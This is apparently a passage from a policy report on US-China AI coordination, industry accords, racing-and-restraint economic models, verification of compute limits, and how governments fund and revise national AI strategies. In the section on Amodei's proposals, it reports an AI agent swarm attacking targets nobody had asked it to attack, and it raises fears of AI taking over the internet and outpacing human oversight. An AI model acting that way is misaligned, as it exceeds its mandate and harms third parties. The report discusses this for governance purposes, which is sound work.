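Testing models together requires more trust, because each side learns something about the other's methods. The US government could start with Chinese open-weight models, which it already tests without needing permission. American officials could send the Chinese government the results showing that GLM-5.2 does not refuse to build software attacks, and invite Chinese laboratories to repeat the tests. The Chinese government has its own reason to want this fixed, because criminals can use the model against Chinese companies too.

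The two governments should be careful about which tests they share. Tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests reveal little, but a detailed hacking test could help a rival train a model that is better at hacking. A developer could cheat by submitting a specially well-behaved version of its model. Testers can detect this by comparing the submitted version with the one the public uses, but the tests would miss any model that the company keeps for its own research.

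Rules on military use are harder to check. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. This should be treated as only the American account unless a Chinese statement supports it. China had already accepted a narrower rule, that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

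Bessent also described the new rule in two different ways. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The second version would let an automatic gun shoot down an incoming missile, but the first might not.

The narrower version would hardly slow the United States, because planning a major operation already takes days or weeks. The broader version would weaken missile defence, where there may be only seconds to react. Under either version, outsiders cannot see whether a commander made a real decision or just clicked a button, and a software update could remove the approval step overnight. The rule therefore depends mostly on self-interest, as neither government wants software to start a war on its own. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement, and that American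 companies still had to keep their lead.

### The White House Accord

None of these measures slows the development of more powerful models, and neither does the main agreement among American companies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from 29 September. Trump signed it with executives of six companies (OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) and published it on his social network, Truth Social. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

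1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including any hacking of outside systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no penalties and creates no legal duties, though its text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that the companies can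 define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This is a serious weakness, because an auditor who examines only what the company chooses may miss the most dangerous work.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models whether the accord would slow the companies down. Three companies each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Safety research gets 5 per cent, and the rest serves customers. A company that finishes sooner has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them wipes out the value of all three. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

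In this model, delay gives safety researchers more time. A racing company will accept one more month of delay only if that month reduces the total danger, which Gan calls cumulative hazard, by at least:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of companies (3), r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 per cent), κ measures how much an earlier finish improves a company's odds of winning (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5). The first part is 0.75 per cent and the second is 7.5 per cent, for a total of 8.25 per cent. If one rule slowed every company equally, nobody's odds of winning would change, and the industry would accept an extra month's delay for a reduction of 0.25 per cent. A racing company therefore needs 33 times as much benefit to accept the same delay.

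| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **All three race** | 50% | 75% |
| **All three race, but spend 25% on safety** | 75% | 54% |
| **One company slows to the pace of the common rule** | 35% at its two rivals | 57% |
| **Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay** | 7.7% | 47% |
| **Common rule, with no limit on delay** | 0.06% | 6% |

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company gains as much from speed as before. The accord's audits could still reduce the danger if they led companies to do more safety research. In the second row, the companies respond to better safety by racing faster, but the chance of catastrophe still falls by 21 percentage points. That is slightly more than one company could achieve by slowing down alone.

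The percentages depend on Gan's starting assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing companies would devote half their computing power to capability. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4 per cent.

The model also leaves out China. The common rule stretches the period from 18 months to 69, a delay of more than four years, but Chinese models were only about six to eight months behind American ones in early 2026. Even the 12-month delay is longer than that lead. American companies could follow such a rule without falling behind only if Chinese developers slowed down too or a chip shortage held them back.

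### When two developers can hold back

In Gan's model, each firm chooses one level of effort and keeps to it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at its own speed, g, which is less than 1. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

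Suppose the firms are level with each other and exactly at the limit of what is safe. If they race, their profits grow at the rate α − β, where α is the benefit of a firm's own progress and β is the harm from its rival's. If they keep pace with safety, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no danger. With a constant disaster rate λ and a discount rate r, the value of each option, relative to current profits, is:

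- **Racing forever:** 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)
- **Keeping pace with safety:** 1/(r − g(α − β))

Holding back is worth more than racing when λ, the annual disaster rate from racing, is greater than (1 − g)(α − β). For example, if racing makes profits grow by 10 per cent a year and safety advances at half of full speed, both firms do better by holding back once the disaster rate exceeds 5 per cent a year.

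Each firm may still be tempted to get ahead while the other holds back. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, while restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint doesn't require a contract in this model. The firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond the safe level and waits until either the safe level or its rival catches up.

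Faster safety progress and more patient owners make restraint easier, while secrecy makes it harder. Suppose a firm can hide its progress for six months and safety advances at half of full speed. The firm can then secretly gain three months' worth of full-speed progress on a rival that is holding back to the pace of safety. This is a good argument for letting outsiders see the models that companies use internally, as well as those they sell.

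The players in this model are profit-seeking firms, although Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Governments care about the harm a disaster would do to their citizens, which should make them more cautious than firms. But they may also fear a rival's victory much more than a company fears losing customers, which could make them less cautious.

### Amodei's proposals and their critics

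Amodei's plan would make progress inside companies easier to see. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of agents, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, had attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

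Pacing, as Amodei uses the word, does not mean halting training. It means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they have done so. The plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators:** outside experts work inside each company with much the same access as employees. Anthropic has committed to this whatever its competitors do.
- **Coordination among democracies:** companies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
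- **Global coordination:** democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the call. More than 1,300 computer scientists have signed an open letter to ask the US government to back international work on the tools for pacing. In November, Amodei also proposed US legislation, including outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

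Amodei thinks the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing. That seems right for a single wait, which would take at most three months from a lead of six to eight months. But a company that built two much stronger models in a year could lose up to six months, so the rule would need either Chinese participation or an annual limit on the total delay.

Axios reported that David Sacks, the president's adviser, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. Amodei's company would benefit if testing became too expensive for newcomers. The objection is hard to dismiss because, in Gan's model, two racing companies produce less danger than three, so a rule that shut out a newcomer could both make AI safer and make the established companies richer. Legislators could reduce the problem by applying the rules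 only to the most capable models and paying for newcomers' tests.

The other objection is that a coordinated slowdown could amount to collusion. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Public support is weak evidence of a secret deal. An actual agreement among competitors to delay their products would be more serious, however good the motive, and Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise concerns. It would be safer for the government to set the pace by law after public consultation than for the companies to negotiate it among themselves.

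### Verified limits

A verified limit is a cap that inspectors can check, for example on the computing power a developer may use to train one model. The United States and China have no agreement on such limits, and Kratsios's comments suggest that the current administration would resist one.

Inspectors could check a limit by counting chips, but nobody outside China knows how many it has. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggled chips alone differ by enough to fill five clusters of 100,000 newer accelerators each. An agreement would therefore have to begin with a declaration of existing stocks, and inspectors would need to visit undeclared sites.

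Electricity offers a second check. At 2 kilowatts per chip, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs about 200 megawatts, and its power lines and cooling equipment would be hard to hide from satellites. A government could spread the chips across 20 ordinary-looking sites of 10 megawatts each, but this would slow training and involve many more people who might talk.

A fixed cap on computing power would also loosen every year. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed for a given ability every eight months, developers could do eight times as much with the same chips after two years. Negotiators would need to lower the cap regularly or base it on what models can do in tests.

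How quickly inspectors must catch a cheat depends on how fast AI research is moving. Suppose an agreement holds development to half its present speed, and one country secretly continues at full speed for six months. It gains three months' worth of progress, so a rival that had led by six months or more would still be ahead. But if AI had made the cheat's research ten times as fast as it is now, it would gain 57 months of progress at the present speed ((10 − 0.5) × 6). Annual inspections might be enough in the first case, but the second would require almost continuous monitoring. Governments that may want a verified limit later should therefore start developing and testing inspection methods now.

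Inspectors could learn commercial or military secrets even if everyone complies. Neutral inspectors would reduce this risk, as would sealed devices that record how much computing a chip has done without revealing the model. These devices would have to withstand tampering by the government that owns the building they are in.

### Restraint or the threat of sabotage

Some strategists doubt that the United States should fear a narrower lead. In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue that China's pursuit of AI dominance does not threaten America's existence, because nuclear weapons already protect the country. In their view, a gap matters only if it is large enough to undermine American security. They want the government to invest in AI at home, avoid unnecessary wars and rely less on punitive trade measures. China can retaliate against such measures because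 it controls 98 per cent of the world's gallium supply and 90 per cent of rare earth processing.

This kind of restraint concerns foreign policy, not the speed of AI development. Lonergan and Jensen still want the United States to lead, and they favour looser regulation so that its companies can grow. Their strategy could therefore make war less likely while doing nothing to prevent accidents with advanced AI.

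Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang start from the opposite assumption in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They think superintelligence could give one state such an advantage that rivals would sabotage its project before it succeeded, starting with spying and cyberattacks and bombing data centres if those failed. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every government expects sabotage, each has little reason to try to seize dominance and a reason to negotiate.

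Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), argue that governments cannot see each other's progress clearly and that sabotage may not stop a project for long. Unlike a missile launch, the shift from ordinary AI research to a bid for dominance has no obvious starting point, so a nervous government might attack too early.

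Sabotage may also delay a rival only briefly. If a rival's computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, destroying a fifth of it sets the rival back by about two months (ln 1.25 ÷ ln 3.3 = 0.19 years). The delay would be longer if the attack destroyed the only site able to train the newest model, but a government that expected an attack would spread its chips out. Two months is a small gain from an attack that could start a war between nuclear powers. Threatening sabotage would also contradict a policy of treating sabotage of American data centres as an attack on critical infrastructure.

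The disagreement depends mostly on how much the first country to build superintelligence would gain. If the gain is small or brief, Lonergan and Jensen are right that the United States can tolerate a strong rival. If it is decisive, their strategy is too relaxed, but sabotage would also be most dangerous, because both sides would think they had everything to lose. Nobody knows how large the gain would be, so it makes sense to try the cheaper measures first and leave threats of sabotage out of a published strategy.

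### What middle powers can do

Middle powers would share the harm from a catastrophe but cannot set the pace, because all countries other than the United States and China together have only about 18 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Their leaders have started to ask for restraint. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed calls at the United Nations in September for pacing and coordination, but said the urgency required practical solutions (Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

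The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is one attempt to limit the race. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. According to The Next Web, the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though Google and Meta made promises to Washington about audits when they signed the White House Accord.

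The Paris Call would be more useful if its members filled in the details that Washington and Beijing have left out. They could define a serious incident, for example as any case where an AI system enters another organisation's network without permission, and require a report within 72 hours. They could then offer that definition to Washington and Beijing for their own channel.

Middle powers can also provide help with verification that rivals will not accept from each other. Britain's AI Security Institute already has the skills to test frontier models, and a group of smaller countries could train inspectors whom both Washington and Beijing might admit. China may refuse an institute that works closely with the American government, so the group would need members that both sides trust, such as Singapore or Switzerland. The Netherlands has more direct influence because it could require buyers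 of ASML's machines to record where their chips go. Those records would give future inspectors a starting point.

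## Dividing the budget and revising the plan over ten years

Inspectors, supercomputers, adoption programmes and spare transformers all cost money, and many of them need the same electricity, engineers and ministerial attention. A government therefore has to choose between good measures and revise its choices as AI changes.

### Choosing between competing goals

Finance ministries usually rank projects by benefit per dollar, which works only when money is the scarcest resource. Suppose a model-testing centre costs $50 million a year, needs 100 security engineers and prevents $200 million of harm. A programme to defend hospitals costs $100 million, needs 50 engineers and prevents $250 million. The testing centre prevents more harm per dollar ($4 against $2.50), but if the country can find only 100 engineers, the hospital programme is the better choice because it prevents more harm per engineer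 ($5 million against $2 million). Officials should first identify which resource will run out soonest, which in many countries will be engineers or grid connections.

Political capital is also limited, though it can't be counted. A minister who overrides local objections to a data centre may have little goodwill left for building a power line that a whole region needs.

Some goals have no common unit, so ministers have to decide how much each one matters. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, score AI policies on five goals: safety, national security, civil rights, competition and industrial policy. The scores measure how strongly a policy emphasises each goal, not whether it would work. The method is useful because the weights are visible and critics can change them. If one policy scores 8 for the economy and 3 for security, and another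 scores 5 and 7, the first wins whenever the economy gets more than about 57 per cent of the weight. Ministers who disagree can then argue about that weight. Carvão and colleagues also warn against using a commercial chatbot to do the scoring, because the answers vary with the model and the wording of the question.

These are the main conflicts in a national AI strategy, with a rule of thumb for each:

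| Conflict | Case for the first | Case for the second | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast release or security** | People get better tools sooner | Defenders have time to repair flaws | Delay only models whose hacking ability jumps in tests |
| **Export sales or denial** | Income, and foreign developers who build on the seller's technology | Extra months of lead | Deny what the rival cannot make, and say when the controls will end |
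| **Domestic supply or low cost** | Services keep running if a foreign supplier withdraws | More money for other goals | Pay for tested backups before full replacements |
| **Military speed or testing** | Units get new models while the lead lasts | Fewer strikes on the wrong targets | Set deadlines for office software, and none for software that selects targets |
| **A lead or stability** | Bargaining power, and time for safety work | Rivals have less reason to hurry or attack | Begin with steps that cost no lead, such as an incident channel |

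Other measures help with both aims:

| Measure | Economic benefit | Security benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Training staff who use AI** | Firms get more out of the tools | Staff notice wrong or strange results |
| **Standard connections between systems** | Customers can move to a cheaper supplier | Customers can replace a supplier that withdraws |
| **Independent model testing** | Buyers learn which products work | Defenders learn what attackers will soon be able to do |
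| **Data centres that ride through voltage dips** | Fewer interruptions for customers | One fault disconnects fewer sites |

The measures in the second table should usually get money first. Most are cheap, and a later government with different priorities would still have a reason to keep them.

### Planning without a reliable forecast

The heads of the leading laboratories expect very capable AI to arrive early in any ten-year plan that starts now. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years. In November Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, gave a provisional 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI", a lower standard, before 2028, according to Digg. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said in January that something equivalent could arrive in 12 to 24 months. Johanna Costigan recalls that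 prediction in DigiChina's forum on the five-year plan and points out that laboratory leaders can gain whether they meet such a target or miss it.

Sceptics expect much slower change. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would take decades to transform the economy, because organisations change slowly even when the technology improves quickly. Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.7 per cent over a decade rests partly on similar reasoning. Both predate the current models, but better models do not refute the argument that organisations such as hospitals and insurers reorganise slowly.

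In a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) said that companies were already using AI to build their next models and that it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go (quoted in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

A government that accepted Legg's figure would still face a 35 per cent chance that Minimal AGI had not arrived by the end of 2027, with most of its ten-year plan remaining. Its budget also depends on much besides the arrival date, such as whether foreign companies will sell the new system, how soon firms will adopt it, and who will use it in attacks.

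Planners of a ten-year AI strategy face what they call deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on how causes lead to results. They write several scenarios instead of choosing one forecast, and work out how each plan would do in each. A plan's regret in a scenario is how much worse it does than the best plan for that scenario. The minimax regret rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest.

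The rule is convenient because it needs no probabilities, but it gives a far-fetched scenario as much influence as a likely one. Officials can also tilt the answer by choosing which scenarios to include. It makes sense to have outsiders propose some of them and to check the result against rough probabilities.

Planners can also favour reversible commitments. Carvão and colleagues describe the Collingridge dilemma, in which a government can easily change course early in a technology's life but does not yet know the effects, and by the time it knows them, change is expensive. Reversible commitments ease the dilemma but cost more. Suppose a binding five-year cloud contract costs $100 million a year, while one-year contracts cost $115 million. If the government stays for five years, the short contracts cost $75 million more. If it leaves after two, they save $270 million. The short contracts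 are cheaper on average if the chance of leaving after two years is above about 22 per cent (75/345).

Decisions that are hard or impossible to undo, such as publishing a model's weights or closing a research group, deserve the longest discussion.

China's planners already hedge in this way. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) reports that the new five-year plan calls for several technical routes to general AI and supports both large general models and smaller industry-specific ones. The commission, which advises Congress, interprets this as a deliberate response to China's shortage of chips.

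### A middle power with $20 billion

An invented example shows how regret works. A middle power has $20 billion to spend over ten years and is considering three portfolios. Each puts $12 billion into one of three purposes and $4 billion into each of the other two. For scale, $4 billion would pay for a cluster of 20,000 accelerators for the decade, with some left over for research grants.

| Billions of dollars | Compute-heavy | Adoption-heavy | Resilience-heavy |
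|---|---|---|---|
| **Public computing and research** | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| **Training, advice and public services** | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| **Cyber defence, backups and model testing** | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The government considers three scenarios:

- **Slow spread:** AI improves steadily, firms take most of the decade to reorganise around it, and foreign suppliers stay reliable.
- **Fast and open:** AI can do most office work by 2030, and foreign companies sell it to everyone.
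- **Fast and hostile:** AI is just as capable, but attackers use it against essential services, and a foreign supplier withdraws its best models for a year.

The next table gives the benefit of each portfolio in billions of dollars over the ten years. **Every figure is an assumption.** Adoption brings the most benefit when AI is useful and available, and the least when thousands of organisations that have come to depend on it lose access or are attacked. Public computing helps in the hostile scenario because the country can run open-weight models on its own machines. It adds less in the open scenario, where anyone can rent foreign capacity.

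| Assumed benefit | Slow spread | Fast and open | Fast and hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute-heavy** | 24 | 50 | 20 |
| **Adoption-heavy** | 32 | 90 | 5 |
| **Resilience-heavy** | 18 | 55 | 50 |

Subtracting each score from the best in its column gives the regret:

| Regret | Slow spread | Fast and open | Fast and hostile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute-heavy** | 8 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
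| **Adoption-heavy** | 0 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| **Resilience-heavy** | 14 | 35 | 0 | 35 |

The resilience-heavy portfolio is the best choice under the minimax regret rule. But if all three scenarios are equally likely, the adoption-heavy portfolio has a slightly higher average benefit, $42.3 billion against $41 billion. The resilience-heavy portfolio has the higher average if the probability of the hostile scenario is above about 35 per cent and the rest is split equally between the other two.

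The most important assumption is the 5 in the adoption row. If the adoption-heavy portfolio kept more than $15 billion of its benefit in the hostile scenario, its largest regret would fall below 35, and it would rank first under both methods. A government could raise that number by requiring firms that take adoption money to keep a working manual procedure and a tested second supplier, which would cost little compared with the grants.

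A mixture does better than any of the three. If benefits rise in proportion to spending, putting $4 billion into computing, $7.5 billion into adoption and $8.5 billion into resilience lowers the largest regret to about $20 billion. The real gain might be greater, because the first few backups protect the most important services and later ones protect less.

The government also need not commit all the money in the first year. It could spend $8 billion on the mixture, wait to see which scenario is unfolding, and put the other $12 billion into the portfolio that best suits that scenario. The largest regret would then be about $8 billion. This assumes that money works as well when spent later, which is too optimistic in the hostile scenario because an attack could come in the second year. The government should therefore spend on resilience early, but it can postpone large chip purchases.

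Recent British experience suggests that the hostile scenario deserves serious weight. Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre that month than in the previous six months combined. Better detection might explain some of the rise, but probably not all.

### What happened to two earlier plans

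China easily passed its main numerical target for 2025. Its 2017 plan called for a core AI industry worth more than 400 billion yuan by then. By late 2026 the industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan, which also exceeded the 2030 target. Even if a third of that had been added during 2026, the industry would have been worth 800 billion yuan at the end of 2025, twice the target.

That success is weaker evidence for the plan than it seems, because AI grew quickly almost everywhere and nobody knows how large the Chinese industry would have become without the plan. Officials also have some freedom to decide which companies count as part of the "core" industry. And because the country beat the target four years early, the target stopped guiding decisions well before its deadline.

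The other 2025 goal, to lead the world in "some" technologies, was worded so loosely that China was almost certain to meet it. Its lead in robotaxis gives it a reasonable claim to have done so, even though its best language models still trailed American ones and it still lacked advanced chips.

In 2017, China's planners could not have foreseen ChatGPT or the American chip controls of 2022. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society points out in the DigiChina forum that even the five-year plan of 2021 came before both. China has since kept the 2017 plan but replaced parts of it, changing its targets to cover adoption and self-reliance.

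Targets also caused some problems. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China describes in the same forum how local governments raced to build data centres to meet them, often without considering the grid or demand. The new plan gives central planners more control over where to build.

Britain's ten-year plan was shorter-lived. The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) set three goals, none with a numerical target: more AI discoveries made and commercialised in Britain, the "highest amount of economic and productivity growth due to AI", and the world's most trusted and pro-innovation system of AI governance. The government promised to publish quantitative indicators regularly, made the Office for AI responsible for delivery, and asked the AI Council, a group of independent experts, to hold it to account.

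According to the UK government's *AI Council* page, the council last met on 21 June 2023, 21 months after the strategy appeared. The government later merged the Office for AI into the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and dropped the office's name, explaining that AI had become central to the whole department. A white paper on regulation, due in early 2022, came out in March 2023. By January 2025 a new government had its own AI plan, and the ten-year strategy had in effect ended after less than three and a half years.

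AISI has lasted better than any of the actions listed in the 2021 strategy, which did not include it. The strategy promised only to coordinate the assessment of long-term risks across government. Rishi Sunak's government set up AISI in 2023, and two later prime ministers from another party have kept it and increased its budget. It had tested 30 frontier models by January 2026, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) progress update. An institution with skilled staff and results that ministers use seems harder for a government to abandon than a target.

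### Why paperwork outruns construction

The American plan is younger, but the Wilson Center has already checked all 103 of the recommendations it counted. This was their status on 27 August 2026, 13 months after the White House published them:

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Completed** | 7 | 7% |
| **Partly implemented** | 54 | 52% |
| **In progress** | 9 | 9% |
| **Not publicly verifiable** | 33 | 32% |

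"Completed" here means only that an agency had produced a public administrative output. Most of the evidence is guidance, requests for information, calls for proposals, task forces and choices of site. There is much less evidence of trained workers, running equipment or finished deals. The export programme, for example, had received 78 applications, but the Commerce Department had not publicly named any priority packages. The government had set up purchasing tools for AI, but the Government Accountability Office found that four agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their purchases.

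The Wilson Center's explanation is that a department can meet some recommendations by issuing a document, while others need construction, money from Congress, or agreement with companies and foreign governments. A guidance document may need one approval, but a data centre needs a site, permits, a power contract, finance and equipment. If each of those five steps has an independent 80 per cent chance of finishing on time, the chance that all five do is 33 per cent (0.8⁵).

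The count is a poor measure of overall performance because some of the 33 unverifiable recommendations may be finished but secret, and a large power project matters more than several reports. The Wilson Center blames the slow construction more on the general difficulty of building in America than on the administration. GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* gives a more favourable account of the same year, citing programmes that agencies now use. It counts "more than 90" actions rather than 103.

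Governments tend to report better results when they assess their own work. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that agencies had completed on schedule all of the more than one hundred actions due in the first year of President Biden's AI order. Stanford HAI had earlier checked the first 21 requirements and confirmed that agencies had fully carried out 11 and were working on eight, but it could not confirm the White House's claim that the other two were complete. The reported progress did not protect the order, which President Trump revoked less than three months after the White House's announcement.

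British ministers reported in January 2026 that they had met 38 of the 50 actions in their newer plan. They had designated five zones for data centres but listed moving them "from designation to delivery" as work still to do. Delivering a zone requires work beyond ministerial approval, such as connecting it to power.

An annual report would be more useful with two columns for each action, one listing what the government has issued and the other what has changed outside government. For a data-centre zone, the first might record the date of designation and the second the megawatts in use. The Wilson Center wants Congress to require a regular public report on all 103 recommendations. Congress should also ask for the second column, because agencies could otherwise list only the documents they have issued.

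### An owner, stable money and an auditor

A strategy needs one person who controls its budget and answers for its results. Britain has found this hard to maintain. Burnham's government abolished DSIT in July 2026, just over three years after its creation. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, Dunlop explains that science went to the business department, digital government to the culture department and AI to the centre of government. Dunlop thinks this was a mistake, because such changes can cost hundreds of millions of pounds and the AI minister no longer has a united department. Koopman (2026) reports in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that ministers admitted in September that parts of the old department still had no new home.

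The government has responded with an AI Taskforce modelled on the one that bought Britain's Covid vaccines. Dunlop accepts that DSIT at first struggled to influence the rest of government, and a taskforce close to the prime minister may do better. But the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) sets out confusing lines of responsibility. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads the taskforce, which reports to both Narayan and the cabinet secretary, while its chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister. If adoption in hospitals stalls, Parliament could reasonably question any of them. AI policy also lacks the clear end point and single product to buy that the vaccine taskforce had.

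A project can lose its funding even more easily than its owner. In August 2024 the UK's new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of technology projects that its predecessor had announced less than a year earlier, including £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, according to the BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024) reports that the science secretary, Peter Kyle, told MPs the supercomputer project "did not exist" because the previous government had never allocated the money. In June 2025 the Labour government restored up to £750 million. By then the Edinburgh project had lost ten months, and researchers had learned not to rely on funding announcements.

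No parliament can stop a later one from cancelling a project, but ministers can make cancellation less likely. They can get the money approved in the budget before announcing it, sign contracts early, and publish what stopping would cost. These steps also make commitments harder to reverse, so a government should protect only what takes longest to build. Doctoral training, research institutes and grid connections need stable funding for most of a decade. Chip orders, cloud contracts and grants to firms can run for one to three years, so that a new government can change that part of the plan.

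Even a government that faces no elections cannot guarantee ten years of funding. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, China's main budget revenue fell in 2025 for the first time in over 30 years, excluding the pandemic, and its total deficit reached a record 9 per cent of GDP. The commission also thinks that Xi Jinping's concentration of power explains much of the continuity between plans, and may make it harder for officials to say when a policy is failing.

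Ministers created Britain's AI Council and later ended it, so the plan's auditor should be a body that they cannot close. The National Audit Office, which works for Parliament, showed its value when it reviewed an early draft of the government's plan for AI in public services. Its *Government encouraged to tackle barriers to realising the benefits of AI* found that the draft had no overall owner, no funding and no implementation plan with performance measures.

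An auditor cannot force anyone to act. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee followed up with its own recommendations on AI in government. In May 2026, DSIT told the committee that most deadlines had slipped from early 2026 to the autumn or later, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), and two months later the department ceased to exist. When a government reorganises, it should publish a list of who is now responsible for each promise. The auditor also needs some staff with security clearance, who could confirm that an agency has completed secret work without revealing what the work was.

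### When to revise early

A ten-year plan needs a full review every three years or so, but AI can change a great deal between reviews. A government can prepare by naming in advance the events that would make it reopen part of the plan. The thresholds here are examples:

| Trigger | Who would notice | First response |
|---|---|---|
| **An open-weight model breaks into the hardest cyber test network** | National testing institute | Shorten repair deadlines and release reserve money to hospitals |
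| **A foreign supplier withdraws a model for more than a week** | Operators of essential services | Switch to stored models and pay for more machines to run them |
| **AI leads more than half of a major developer's research** | Outside evaluators at the company | Rewrite the scenarios and expand model testing |
| **Business adoption falls a year behind its planned path** | National statistics office | Move money from loans to practical advice |
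| **Private data-centre investment falls by a third in a year** | Finance ministry | Check which targets depended on it, and look for cheap capacity |

China's new five-year plan includes a related idea, "trigger-based regulation". Law professor Angela Huyue Zhang explains in the DigiChina forum that regulators let a technology spread and step in quickly once concrete risks appear. She warns that the resulting swings in regulation can frighten investors, as an earlier crackdown on technology companies did. Publishing the triggers beforehand would make the swings less surprising.

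Britain had to revise its strategy earlier than planned after attackers hit the systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, on Friday 27 November. Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of the attack indicated that the attackers had used AI tools, according to the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026). Officials followed a rehearsed plan and took services offline, and they had found no evidence that personal data was stolen. In its letter, which arrived that Sunday, AISI warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

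By Monday afternoon Burnham had ordered a review of every department's cyber defences and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) adds that the Budget had put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government moved quickly, and the rehearsal clearly helped. But ministers had to work out the policy response over a weekend. A plan with triggers would have settled in advance who gets extra money and which programme it comes from.

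Too many triggers would cause frequent disruption. If each of the five in the table had an independent 10 per cent chance of a false alarm in any year, the government would face at least one false alarm in about 41 per cent of years (1 − 0.9⁵). A trigger should therefore release a limited reserve, perhaps 5 per cent of the annual budget, and start a review lasting no more than 60 days. The government can then make larger changes if the review supports them.

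A full review of the strategy should take place about a year after each general election. A new government will want to change the strategy anyway, and if it has to do so in its first weeks, it will probably cancel whatever its predecessor announced last. Waiting a year would give new ministers time to read the auditor's reports and see which projects are working.
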